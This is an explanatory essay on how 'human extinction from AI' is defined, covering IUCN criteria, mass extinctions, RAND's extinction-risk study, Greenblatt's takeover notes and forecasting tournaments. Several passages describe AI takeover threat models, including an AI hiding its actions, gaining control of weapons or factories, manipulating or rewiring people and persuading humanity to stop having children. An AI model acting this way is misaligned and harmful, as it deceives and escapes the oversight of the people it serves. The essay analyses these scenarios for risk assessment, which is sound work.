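# Whether human extinction from AI means the death of every person, and how soon it would have to happen

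## What "extinction", "extinction event" and "mass death" mean

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would be the end of the human species caused by AI systems, either through their own actions or through people's use of them. The idea was confined for years to a small research literature, but it reached a much wider public in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not define extinction. In this debate, the word may mean that nobody is left alive, that too few people are left to recover, or that people survive but humanity has lost its future.

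Suppose a disaster kills 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. About 830,000 would survive, roughly the population of San Francisco. If they can find one another, grow food and raise children, there may still be humans in a thousand years. Many people would loosely say that such a disaster had wiped out humanity, but whether it counts as extinction depends on whether the term requires every person to die.

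If nobody survives but the last person dies eighty years after the first, whether that is extinction depends on whether extinction has to be quick. This question is easy to confuse with whether everyone has to die, probably because people usually picture an asteroid, which would kill everyone quickly.

### Extinction in biology

Conservation biologists use a strict test for extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a worldwide register of species at risk. In its guidelines for assessors, IUCN (2024) classes a species as Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Assessors may presume this only after exhaustive surveys, across the species' whole historic range and at the right times of day and year, have failed to find a single individual. A species that survives only in captivity or cultivation, or far outside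 its old range, goes into a separate category, Extinct in the Wild, even if only one individual is left.

The test sets no time limit, so a species that dwindles over ten thousand years and one that vanishes in a week both count as extinct. When IUCN writes of a species going extinct in a "very short time", it means within one or two generations of the threatening event, or within three to five years if that is longer. For people, one or two generations would be several decades.

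IUCN does not assess humans, so its rules apply to the 99.99% case only by analogy. A population of 830,000 is far above IUCN's thresholds for a small population, which are 10,000 mature individuals if the population is declining and 1,000 if it is stable. But a separate criterion measures how much of a population has been lost. Under that criterion, the collapse would make any other species Critically Endangered, the most serious category for species still living in the wild, but not extinct.

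IUCN defines extinction as a population of zero, counting every individual, young or old. It makes one exception, for biologists who model a population's future. They may count the population as extinct when, for example, one female remains, or at some higher number, if their model leaves out factors that matter when animals are few (genetics, the sex ratio and the difficulty of finding a mate). The exception is there because the models are limited, which is relevant to anyone who wants to apply a higher threshold from biology to people.

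*Defining the decline*, a glossary of terms for insect decline, calls a species functionally extinct when it can no longer produce a new generation, although individuals may survive for a time. Biologists also use the term more loosely. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* lists three senses, after the ecologist Ivan Jarić: a species too rare to play its part in an ecosystem, a population at very low numbers, and a population that is bound to die out eventually because its breeding keeps failing. Failure to breed is the sense that matters in a debate about human survival.

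*Stochastic extinction*, an explainer for population biologists, treats a lineage as effectively lost once it has little chance, over some stated period, of recovering to a population that replaces itself. That can happen while the number of adults still looks healthy, so head count alone cannot settle whether a species is functionally extinct. A population of 830,000 people of all ages, living in a few regions with food and clean water, would not be functionally extinct. But if no one could have children, a population of 830,000 or even eight billion would be functionally extinct for most of a century before the last person died.

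Ordinary words don't make these distinctions well. *Extaille* notes that "extant", the opposite of "extinct", covers everything from billions of individuals to a single one. A biologist proposed the word "extaille" for species in between, but it never caught on.

### Extinction events in the fossil record

Writers on AI also use the term "extinction event", which comes from palaeontology and means the loss of a large share of all species in a geologically short time. An often-used threshold for the largest events, mass extinctions, is the loss of at least 75% of species within two million years, which the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues proposed in 2011. Linke and Clements (2024), in *A Sixth Mass Extinction?*, compare this with an older and vaguer definition by Jack Sepkoski, who required a substantial rise in extinction across more than one widespread major group within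 a relatively short interval of geological time. They conclude that the field has no agreed definition. Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill (2023), in *Forty years later*, are even more sceptical of the 75% figure. They treat it as an after-the-fact description of events that palaeontologists had already identified on other grounds, and add that on one recalculation only the worst of the five famous cases, at the end of the Permian some 250 million years ago, reaches it.

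On any of these definitions, the loss of one species is not an extinction event, so human extinction would not be one if the rest of life carried on. Marshall and colleagues point out that the extinction of the large mammals of the Ice Age does not qualify either, because it affected only one major group. An AI that killed most living things would cause an extinction event in the palaeontologist's sense, even if a few thousand people survived in shelters.

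Such an event can be slow by human standards. At the end of the Triassic period, about 200 million years ago, a loss of oxygen from the seas drove the extinctions and lasted some 50,000 years, around ten times the length of written history. Marshall and colleagues describe some events as relatively sudden and others as probably lasting hundreds of thousands of years or more. The papers that Linke and Clements review suggest that current rates of species loss could bring a mass extinction within about three centuries, which is very quick in geological terms but spans about ten human generations.

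The fossil record is also unreliable here because past mass extinctions may have been "mass rarity events", according to work that *Marine conservation palaeobiology* cites. A species that becomes very rare leaves much the same trace in the rocks as one that disappears, so fossils might look the same whether 830,000 people survived or none did.

### How many people would be left

Mass death means that a large share of humanity dies, from millions of people to nearly everyone, but some people survive. Percentages obscure most of this range.

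| Share of humanity that dies | Deaths | Survivors | Survivors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 7.5 billion | the world in the mid-2010s |
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 4.15 billion | the world in the mid-1970s |
| 99% | 8.22 billion | 83 million | Germany |
| 99.99% | 8.2992 billion | 830,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.9999% | 8.29999 billion | 8,300 | a small town |

Raising the death toll from 99% to 99.9999% of humanity adds about 83 million deaths, or 1% of the population, and divides the number of survivors by ten thousand. The bottom three rows therefore look similar to someone counting deaths but very different to someone asking whether humanity will continue. Much of the disagreement over the word "extinction" comes from people focusing on different columns.

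No row of the table is an obvious place to draw the line between mass death and extinction. Linke and Clements argue that "mass extinction" has the same problem as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain of sand turns a scattering into a heap. It is hard to say why losing 75% of species should qualify and losing 73% should not. Similarly, no single death before the last one turns mass death into extinction, so zero survivors is the only sharp boundary. Anyone who draws the line at a higher number needs a reason for choosing it over a slightly different one.

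### Definitions in law and policy

United States law defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ...", but does not define human extinction. The definition comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, and is now in section 821 of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. The definitions there specify that "basic need" includes food, water and shelter, but give neither a number of survivors nor a period of time for human extinction. Global catastrophic risk is defined separately as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm civilisation worldwide or set it back.

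The act requires officials to assess the risks, add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans, and test that strategy in an exercise. These duties seem to depend little on exactly where extinction begins, so the gap probably does little harm for now. It would matter more if a later law made a duty or a payment depend on whether an outcome counts as human extinction. Linke and Clements mention a British precedent, the Housing Act of 1996, in which readers interpreted terms such as "vulnerable" differently, making it harder for homeless people to get housing.

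The research institute RAND (2024) carried out the assessment for the US government, and its authors noticed the problem. They set out several competing readings. On one, extinction happens only when the population reaches zero. On another, it happens when the population falls below some threshold, such as 5,000 people. Other disputes concern what counts as humanity in the first place. People might have to live underground for good, or lose their free will to some powerful manipulator, or upload their minds to computers. Some thinkers would call any successors with a causal link to today's humans a continuation of humanity, and others would call the same outcome its end. (The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), counts at least six distinct types of human extinction.)

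RAND did not choose between these readings. It added well-being and the stability of institutions to the number of deaths as consequences it would assess. That is a sensible way to plan for disasters, but it does not make the word more precise.

RAND is more definite about speed, and counts both fast and slow catastrophes as global catastrophic risks. Its examples are an asteroid, which might bring catastrophe rapidly, and the spread of AI through critical infrastructure, which might lead to the collapse of civilisation as harm accumulates over a long time. It contrasts this with a paper for the United Nations disaster office, which sets a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of humanity, far short of the first row of the table, and the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 easily exceeds that threshold. Cardiovascular disease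 kills more than 20 million people every year, which also exceeds the threshold, but the definition does not seem to cover the disease. RAND infers that the definition is implicitly limited to something new with a sudden onset. People may make the same assumption when they hear "extinction" and picture everyone dying in a single day.

AI laws use much lower figures. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act put the figure at 100 people when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The governor signed it that December on terms that brought it closer to California's law.

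Some terms describe what the AI does or what happens to people's power, without specifying how many people die. Misaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, and it is compatible with every row of the table or with no deaths. Disempowerment means that humans are alive but no longer have a real say over their future. Permanent disempowerment may count as an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers extinction a useful concept but finds that it does not cover all the cases of interest.

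## The view that extinction means nobody is left

On the strictest view, humanity becomes extinct only when the last human being dies. This is usually called literal extinction. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns compares it to the extinction of the dodo. She rejects the definition for people, but grants that it is simple and makes it easy to say when humanity has gone extinct.

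The simplicity of this view is a real advantage, because it is hard to justify a higher threshold, such as 5,000 survivors, over a slightly different one. It might be difficult to find out whether anyone was left, but the question would still have a definite answer.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, writes that most people understand human extinction as the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "entirely and forever". *Human extinction*, a glossary entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, defines it as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. For other species, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES uses the same test as IUCN in its entry *extinction*.

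Some of the starkest warnings about AI also use "extinction" to mean that nobody is left. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

The other argument for setting the threshold at zero survivors is that a population of zero can't recover. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of a 99% war could have descendants for millions of years. Torres disagrees and thinks extinction is bad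 only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so the last death adds no special loss.

Parfit's argument gives people a reason to care about the end of the species as well as the number of deaths. But it doesn't quite support defining extinction as zero survivors, because survivors who could not have children would also be the last generation.

(There is an odd exception even at zero. Suppose everyone dies, and a thousand years later machines raise children from frozen embryos. Torres also gives a minimal definition, on which extinction has happened if humans existed at one time and none exist at some later time. The thousand-year gap would meet that definition, but humanity would not have disappeared "forever".)

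### RAND's test of AI against the strict standard

The fullest attempt to test AI by this standard is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer, a physical scientist, explains its reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began as sceptics. They doubted that forecasters' estimates of the risk, often between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers, so they tried to work out how AI could cause extinction at all.

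The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute this. The scenario had to end in a "complete wipeout", so global catastrophe and the collapse of society did not qualify. The team asked only whether an AI could cause such an outcome, not whether it would try.

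The team looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They thought that even if an AI could launch every nuclear weapon in the world, some people would probably survive and might rebuild the species, because people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all and some farmland would remain usable.

Disease was a plausible extinction threat, but it would be very hard to kill everyone with it. Killing 99.99% of people would fall well short, since Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A deadlier disease would not be enough by itself either, because some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would still have to reach them.

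The team did not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move to wherever they could still live, if necessary to the poles. But they concluded that deliberate and far more extreme heating could leave nowhere habitable.

So the verdicts depend mostly on whether people in remote places would survive. Weapons and disease have to reach their victims, and the last few thousand people may be harder to reach than everyone else. But extreme heating would make even remote places uninhabitable, so being scattered would be little help. Under a looser standard, such as the death of nine people in ten, remote communities would hardly affect the result.

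Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's peer-reviewed review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), also supports the emphasis on dispersal. He writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. He notes that some scholars expect human populations to survive even an asteroid like the one that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs.

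ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a reason to be cautious about judging each threat separately. He considers disease most plausible as a cause of extinction when it combines with other factors, and he expects a nuclear war to severely weaken the world's ability to deal with anything else, so the survivors of one catastrophe might not survive the next.

Vermeer's overall answer is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to achieve, though not completely out of the question. The team identified four capabilities that the AI would need:

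1. It would have to set extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The fourth is on the list because of the strict standard. An AI could wreck civilisation even if it broke down in the process, but to kill everybody it would have to keep operating after society had begun to collapse, when the people who maintain its machines might be gone. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

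The first capability is the most open to dispute. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), argues that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of the AIs' industrial expansion. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes extinction through indifference, in which an AI without extinction as an objective makes the planet unliveable by reshaping its environment for other purposes.

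In RAND's scenarios, an AI has to deceive and outmanoeuvre people who still run the world, whereas in Greenblatt's it has already taken control. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, makes a similar objection, arguing that an AI would take control before causing extinction. RAND's four capabilities are therefore a good account of what an AI would need to cause extinction through a covert attack, but they don't cover everything that might follow an AI takeover.

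### What the strict view excludes

The strict view excludes some terrible outcomes:

- **Near-total death.** If a few thousand people are alive in remote valleys, humanity is not extinct.
- **The collapse of civilisation.** Cities, states, medicine and writing could all disappear while people carried on as farmers or foragers.
- **A captive remnant.** Torres imagines that humanity's successors might keep people in pens like sheep, or in their homes like dogs. The people in the pens would still be alive.
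- **A coerced workforce.** A billion people might do physical work under the direction of an AI, with no say over their future and no way to stop.

A claim that AI is unlikely to cause extinction doesn't rule out mass death, though readers can easily forget this. RAND concluded that nuclear war would not cause extinction by the strict standard, yet Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic, and RAND's conclusion is consistent with billions of deaths.

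Finneron-Burns thinks cases like these count against the definition. In her case Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, so people live on without complex language, art or science. In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three cases, but she holds that humanity has ended.

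A defender of the strict view can agree that these cases are dreadful without calling them extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, regards a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence" as an existential catastrophe, a broader term that already covers what worries Finneron-Burns. Keeping the two terms separate also has some practical value, because things can improve only while people are alive. Someone might free the captives or cure the virus, or life might slowly get better, though the chance may be very small, particularly if an AI acts to prevent it.

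This reply works better for Hell on Earth than for Last Man Standing. If two people cannot rebuild the population, then hoping for rescue makes little sense, and the strict definition only delays the point at which we call humanity extinct, even though everyone can foresee that outcome.

### Who counts as dead

The claim that nobody is left is clear only if the rules for counting people are clear, and Greenblatt's footnotes show how quickly those rules become complicated. He puts the chance of literal human extinction after an AI takeover at around 25%, and he has to say what he counts as death for that figure to have a meaning.

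Greenblatt counts some people as dead even though their bodies still work. Under his definition, changing someone without their informed consent counts as death if they would consider the change at least as bad as dying, or if it makes them an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them strongly approve of the AI. He would count all eight billion people as dead, even if their bodies were healthy.

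On the other hand, a person can be alive without a body. An upload is a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer, which then runs the same processes. Bostrom describes a successful upload as keeping the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Greenblatt does not count uploading as death if the person consents, or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it as death if the person does not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection, including when they object because of what happens to them afterwards.

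The phrase "on reflection" matters here because an AI could presumably upload people by force and then edit them until they were grateful, and that gratitude should not settle the matter. Greenblatt's rule about altered minds seems to deal with this, since under it, editing someone's preferences without consent can amount to killing them. But the rule would be hard to apply, because the edited version might be the only witness to what the person would have thought.

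Literal extinction requires every human in the universe to be dead in this sense, as a result of AI takeover and within 300 years of it. Greenblatt doesn't consider it extinction if humans make an informed decision to cease when they could have continued, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He also doesn't count any humans whom an AI might later simulate or create from scratch, unless they really derive from people alive today, so an AI could not undo the extinction by making new people.

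The exception for choice differs greatly from the strict view in biology, where a species that stops breeding is just as extinct as one that hunters wipe out. A case Torres describes shows the difference. An extraordinarily persuasive superintelligent AI convinces everyone that it is wrong to have children, and the species dies out over 120 years without anyone being killed.

This is plainly extinction by a head count, but under Greenblatt's definition it depends on whether the decision was informed, which is hard to judge when a mind far more capable than any human did the persuading. The exception seems to apply if the AI gave people sound arguments and they freely agreed, but probably not if it used tricks that no one could resist. The definition could therefore count one world as extinction but not another with the same number of births and deaths. That may be right for someone who wants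 to know whether AI has wronged humanity, but it makes "literal" extinction partly a moral judgement.

### Who counts as human

Torres's kinds of extinction also help clarify what has to disappear for humanity to be extinct. The simplest is demographic extinction, in which the population falls to zero. The philosopher Rubén Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, an essay in Spanish on Torres's work, describes phyletic extinction as the end of a particular species, which could happen if its members turned into something else. He contrasts this with normative extinction, the end of whatever properties people consider important about humanity.

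Either can happen without the other. Mantella's example of phyletic extinction alone is the conversion of human minds into software. His suggested example of the reverse is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but loses its "humanity".

Torres defines three kinds of extinction in the Salon essay *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023). Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction means that it dies out forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction, in this narrower version, means that successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

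Another kind is premature extinction, which Torres discusses on FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* (2023). Extinction can come too early only if humanity still had something to do, and Torres suggests completing science's picture of reality. According to Mantella, Torres admits that it would be a pity for humanity to die out before then, but treats this as a preference and not as a moral claim.

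Other philosophers have changed what "human" means instead. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. Torres points out that such broad definitions could apply to an AI that had killed everyone. Humanity would survive on Bostrom's definition, because the AI would be intelligent life from Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's, the AI would also have to count as a descendant and have at least comparable moral status.

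The table compares two cases. In the first, everyone alive freely agrees to be uploaded, the process destroys their bodies, and no biological human is ever born afterwards. In the second, an AI kills everyone and continues to exist without them.

| Definition | Everyone agrees to be uploaded | An AI kills everyone and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| No living *Homo sapiens* (EA Forum) | Extinct | Extinct |
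| Literal extinction (Greenblatt) | Not extinct | Extinct |
| Terminal extinction (Torres) | Extinct | Extinct |
| Final extinction (Torres) | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| Normative extinction (Torres) | Extinct only if the uploads lack something essential | Extinct only if the AI lacks something essential |
| No Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| No humans or descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Not extinct if the uploads qualify | Not extinct if the AI qualifies |
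| No human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Extinct | Extinct |

Of these definitions, only Greenblatt's separates the two cases whatever the machines are like, because it depends on what happened to the people who were alive, while the others depend on what exists afterwards. This seems a sensible way to judge a takeover, since most people would see an enormous difference between a world that everyone chose and one in which everyone was killed.

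This view has a weakness when only some people consent to being uploaded. Suppose one person agrees and the AI uploads the other 8.3 billion by force, against what they would want on reflection. Greenblatt would count 8.3 billion deaths but not literal extinction, because one human is still alive as software. A biologist would call it extinction. A scan might also make only a copy while the original person dies, in which case even the volunteer misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

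Finneron-Burns rejects the idea that uploads or AI could carry humanity on, even if they think, create and flourish as well as people do. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that whether humans or machines do these things may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it matters to humans because they feel a kinship with their own kind. Although this will not persuade someone who feels the same kinship with an upload of their mother, it explains why many people would consider the species worth keeping even if something more intelligent could replace it.

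The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued for engineering humanity's extinction so that its resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres describes thinkers who would welcome terminal extinction once worthy successors had arrived, but want to avoid final extinction. Torres suspects that many warnings about AI come from this outlook, and that the people giving them are not especially concerned about *Homo sapiens*.

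That is a good reason to ask someone who opposes "human extinction" what they want to preserve, but a weaker reason to dismiss the warnings. Torres accepts that even this group would consider it a catastrophe if a misaligned AI killed everyone and spent the rest of time making paperclips. The group differs from everybody else in approving of some replacements for humanity.

Altered descendants are a harder case still, because there may be no moment of replacement. Torres imagines genetic engineering producing a new species of "posthumans" within one or two generations, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. This would be terminal but not final extinction, and Greenblatt would not call it extinction at all if everyone had given informed consent. *Extinct and Alive*, a peer-reviewed paper on species that technology has altered, raises the possibility that a kind of organism can be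 extinct while its members are still living.

If the changes were small and spread over fifty generations, each child would clearly belong to the same species as its parents, but the last generation might be nothing like the first. Nobody could then say who the last human being was, so a threshold of zero humans would be as vague as a threshold of 5,000.

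## The view that too few survivors to recover counts as extinction

Some researchers count humanity as extinct even if a few thousand people are still alive. Forecasters do this partly because a forecasting question needs an answer that someone could check, and it is easier to show that fewer than 5,000 people remain than to prove that nobody does. Biologists do it because a population can be so small that it will probably die out anyway.

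These reasons can lead to different numbers. A forecaster can choose any round figure low enough to stand in for extinction, but a biologist who thinks 5,000 people are too few to recover has to show it. Whether they could recover depends on where they live, how many children they can raise and what killed everyone else.

### A threshold of 5,000 people

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. They also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would meet this threshold.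 He writes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over a few decades.

Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions about things like foreign elections and the price of gold. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the procedure in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants made forecasts alone, revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, revised them again in mixed teams, and then saw other teams' forecasts. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the institute rewarded participants for guessing each other's forecasts when the questions concerned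 distant dates.

The researcher Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
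| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. Every case of extinction would also be a catastrophe, because the population could not fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100 without losing a tenth of its people in some five-year period. These ratios of medians are rough, but they suggest that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 survivors.

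The definition also affects which danger looks worse. The median superforecaster thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to leave fewer than 5,000 people (0.38% against 0.074%). Alexander suggests that this may be because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors. Hadshar reports that some participants doubted it would, arguing that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little incentive to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them.

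In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament's report, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion had no material effect on either group's views. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

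### What later forecasts add

The tournament's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions that had answers by then. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

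This might seem to vindicate the experts' higher estimates of extinction, but the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. Slow progress was also only part of the superforecasters' case. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, well before the end of the century. When a later survey told participants to assume human-level AI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (That survey asked about "human extinction" without mentioning 5,000 people, so part of the change could come from the wording.)

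The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked about much smaller disasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, so here the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group. But even a tenth of humanity is more than 16 million times as many people as 50, so we can infer very little about extinction from these figures.

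People often leave out the threshold when they repeat an estimate. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports this as a 25% estimate of human extinction within a few decades. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) keeps the threshold when it cites the prediction platform Metaculus. It gives the average forecast, as of March 2026, as a 5% chance of extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100.

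### A population that stays small for a million years

Under the tournament's threshold of 5,000, a fall to 4,000 survivors would count as extinction whether they died out within a century or had a billion descendants.

The institute used a different test in April and May 2023, when it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked them about existential catastrophe, which they defined as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, starting before 2100, the population stayed below one million for at least a million years, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for as long. (The economic test could apply to a billion people, if each produced less than $1,000 a year.)

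The two definitions disagree about some simple cases. The table leaves the economic test aside.

| What happens before 2100 and afterwards | Fewer than 5,000 people | Below one million for a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 830,000 people survive and their descendants repopulate the world | Not extinct | No collapse |
| 830,000 people survive and the population never grows | Not extinct | Collapse |
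| 4,000 people survive and their descendants repopulate the world | Extinct | No collapse |
| 4,000 people survive and the last one dies 200 years later | Extinct | Collapse |

The million-year test is closer to what people mean by a failure to recover, but nobody will ever be able to check it. A census could in principle settle the tournament's question, but the result could be wrong about whether humanity will recover. I doubt any definition could avoid both problems, because recovery depends on what happens after the survivors are counted.

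By the end of the project, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 20%. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the figures were 1% and 32%. The sceptics' estimate was about eight times higher for this second outcome, so they evidently thought it much harder for AI to wipe out humanity than to kill most people. The gap between the groups was still very large, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a very small number of people would survive.

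### How small is too small

The minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of lasting a stated time. In 1981, the biologist Mark Shaffer proposed a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A 90% chance of lasting a century would require a much smaller population of the same species, so a figure means little without its probability and time span.

One danger for a small population is inbreeding. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that cause harm only when a child inherits the same variant from both parents. In a small group, couples soon share ancestors, so more children inherit two copies, more infants die and fertility falls. How fast inbreeding builds up depends on the effective population size, *N*. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of leaving children, that would lose genetic variation at the same rate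 as the real one. It is usually well below the head count, because some people are too old or too young to have children and some families are much larger than others. In each generation the population loses about 1/(2*N*) of its remaining variation.

A group of 100 people with an effective size of 30 loses about 1.7% of its genetic variation per generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years, it has lost about 15%, and a typical child is more inbred than the child of two half-siblings. A town of 5,000 with an effective size of 1,500 loses only about 0.3% over the same period.

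Chance also affects small populations more. If only five children are born in a generation, there is a one in sixteen chance that they will all be the same sex. With fifty children, the chance is less than one in 500 trillion. A boat accident or a few deaths in childbirth could remove most of the young adults in a tiny group, but would hardly affect a town of thousands.

Local disasters, such as floods, epidemics and failed harvests, are another danger. A larger population is little protection if everyone lives in the same valley and a disaster destroys all of it. These dangers also reinforce one another. An epidemic leaves fewer possible partners, which increases inbreeding. The next generation is then less healthy and less able to withstand another epidemic.

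The estimates vary so much partly because researchers include different dangers. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a spaceship crew on a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people could be enough, but only under strict rules about who had children with whom. The geneticist Ian Franklin suggested in 1980 that an effective size of 50 would avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and that 500 would preserve enough variation for a species to keep adapting. An effective size of 500 might mean a few thousand actual individuals. When Lochran Traill and colleagues pooled published estimates for 212 species in 2007, the median was 4,169 individuals. Other biologists replied that the estimates differ too widely, even within one species, for a single figure to be useful.

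The tournament's threshold of 5,000 is therefore near the cautious end of the range. It would be a reasonable warning sign for an animal we knew little else about, but people can store food, move to better places and avoid having children with close relatives, so they might recover from smaller numbers.

### Five thousand in one town, or in fifty groups

To see how much location matters, compare a single town of 5,000 people with fifty isolated groups of 100, using invented probabilities. Suppose the town has a 10% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone in it, while each small group has a 50% chance per century of dying out from disaster, inbreeding or bad luck. Assume that the groups' fates are independent and that the risks stay the same over time.

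The chance that the town still exists after *t* centuries is 0.9 to the power *t*. The chance that all fifty groups have died out is the chance that one particular group has died out, raised to the fiftieth power. Subtracting that result from one gives the chance that at least one group survives.

| Chance that anyone is alive after | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One town of 5,000 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
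| Fifty isolated groups of 100 | almost 100% | 80% | 5% |

If 5,000 survivors are scattered in fifty separate groups, they are much safer at first than if they all live in one town, because the fifty groups will almost never all fail in the same century. But each group is so fragile that, after six or seven centuries, the town has the better chance. So even with the same number of people and the same risks, which arrangement is safer depends on the time span.

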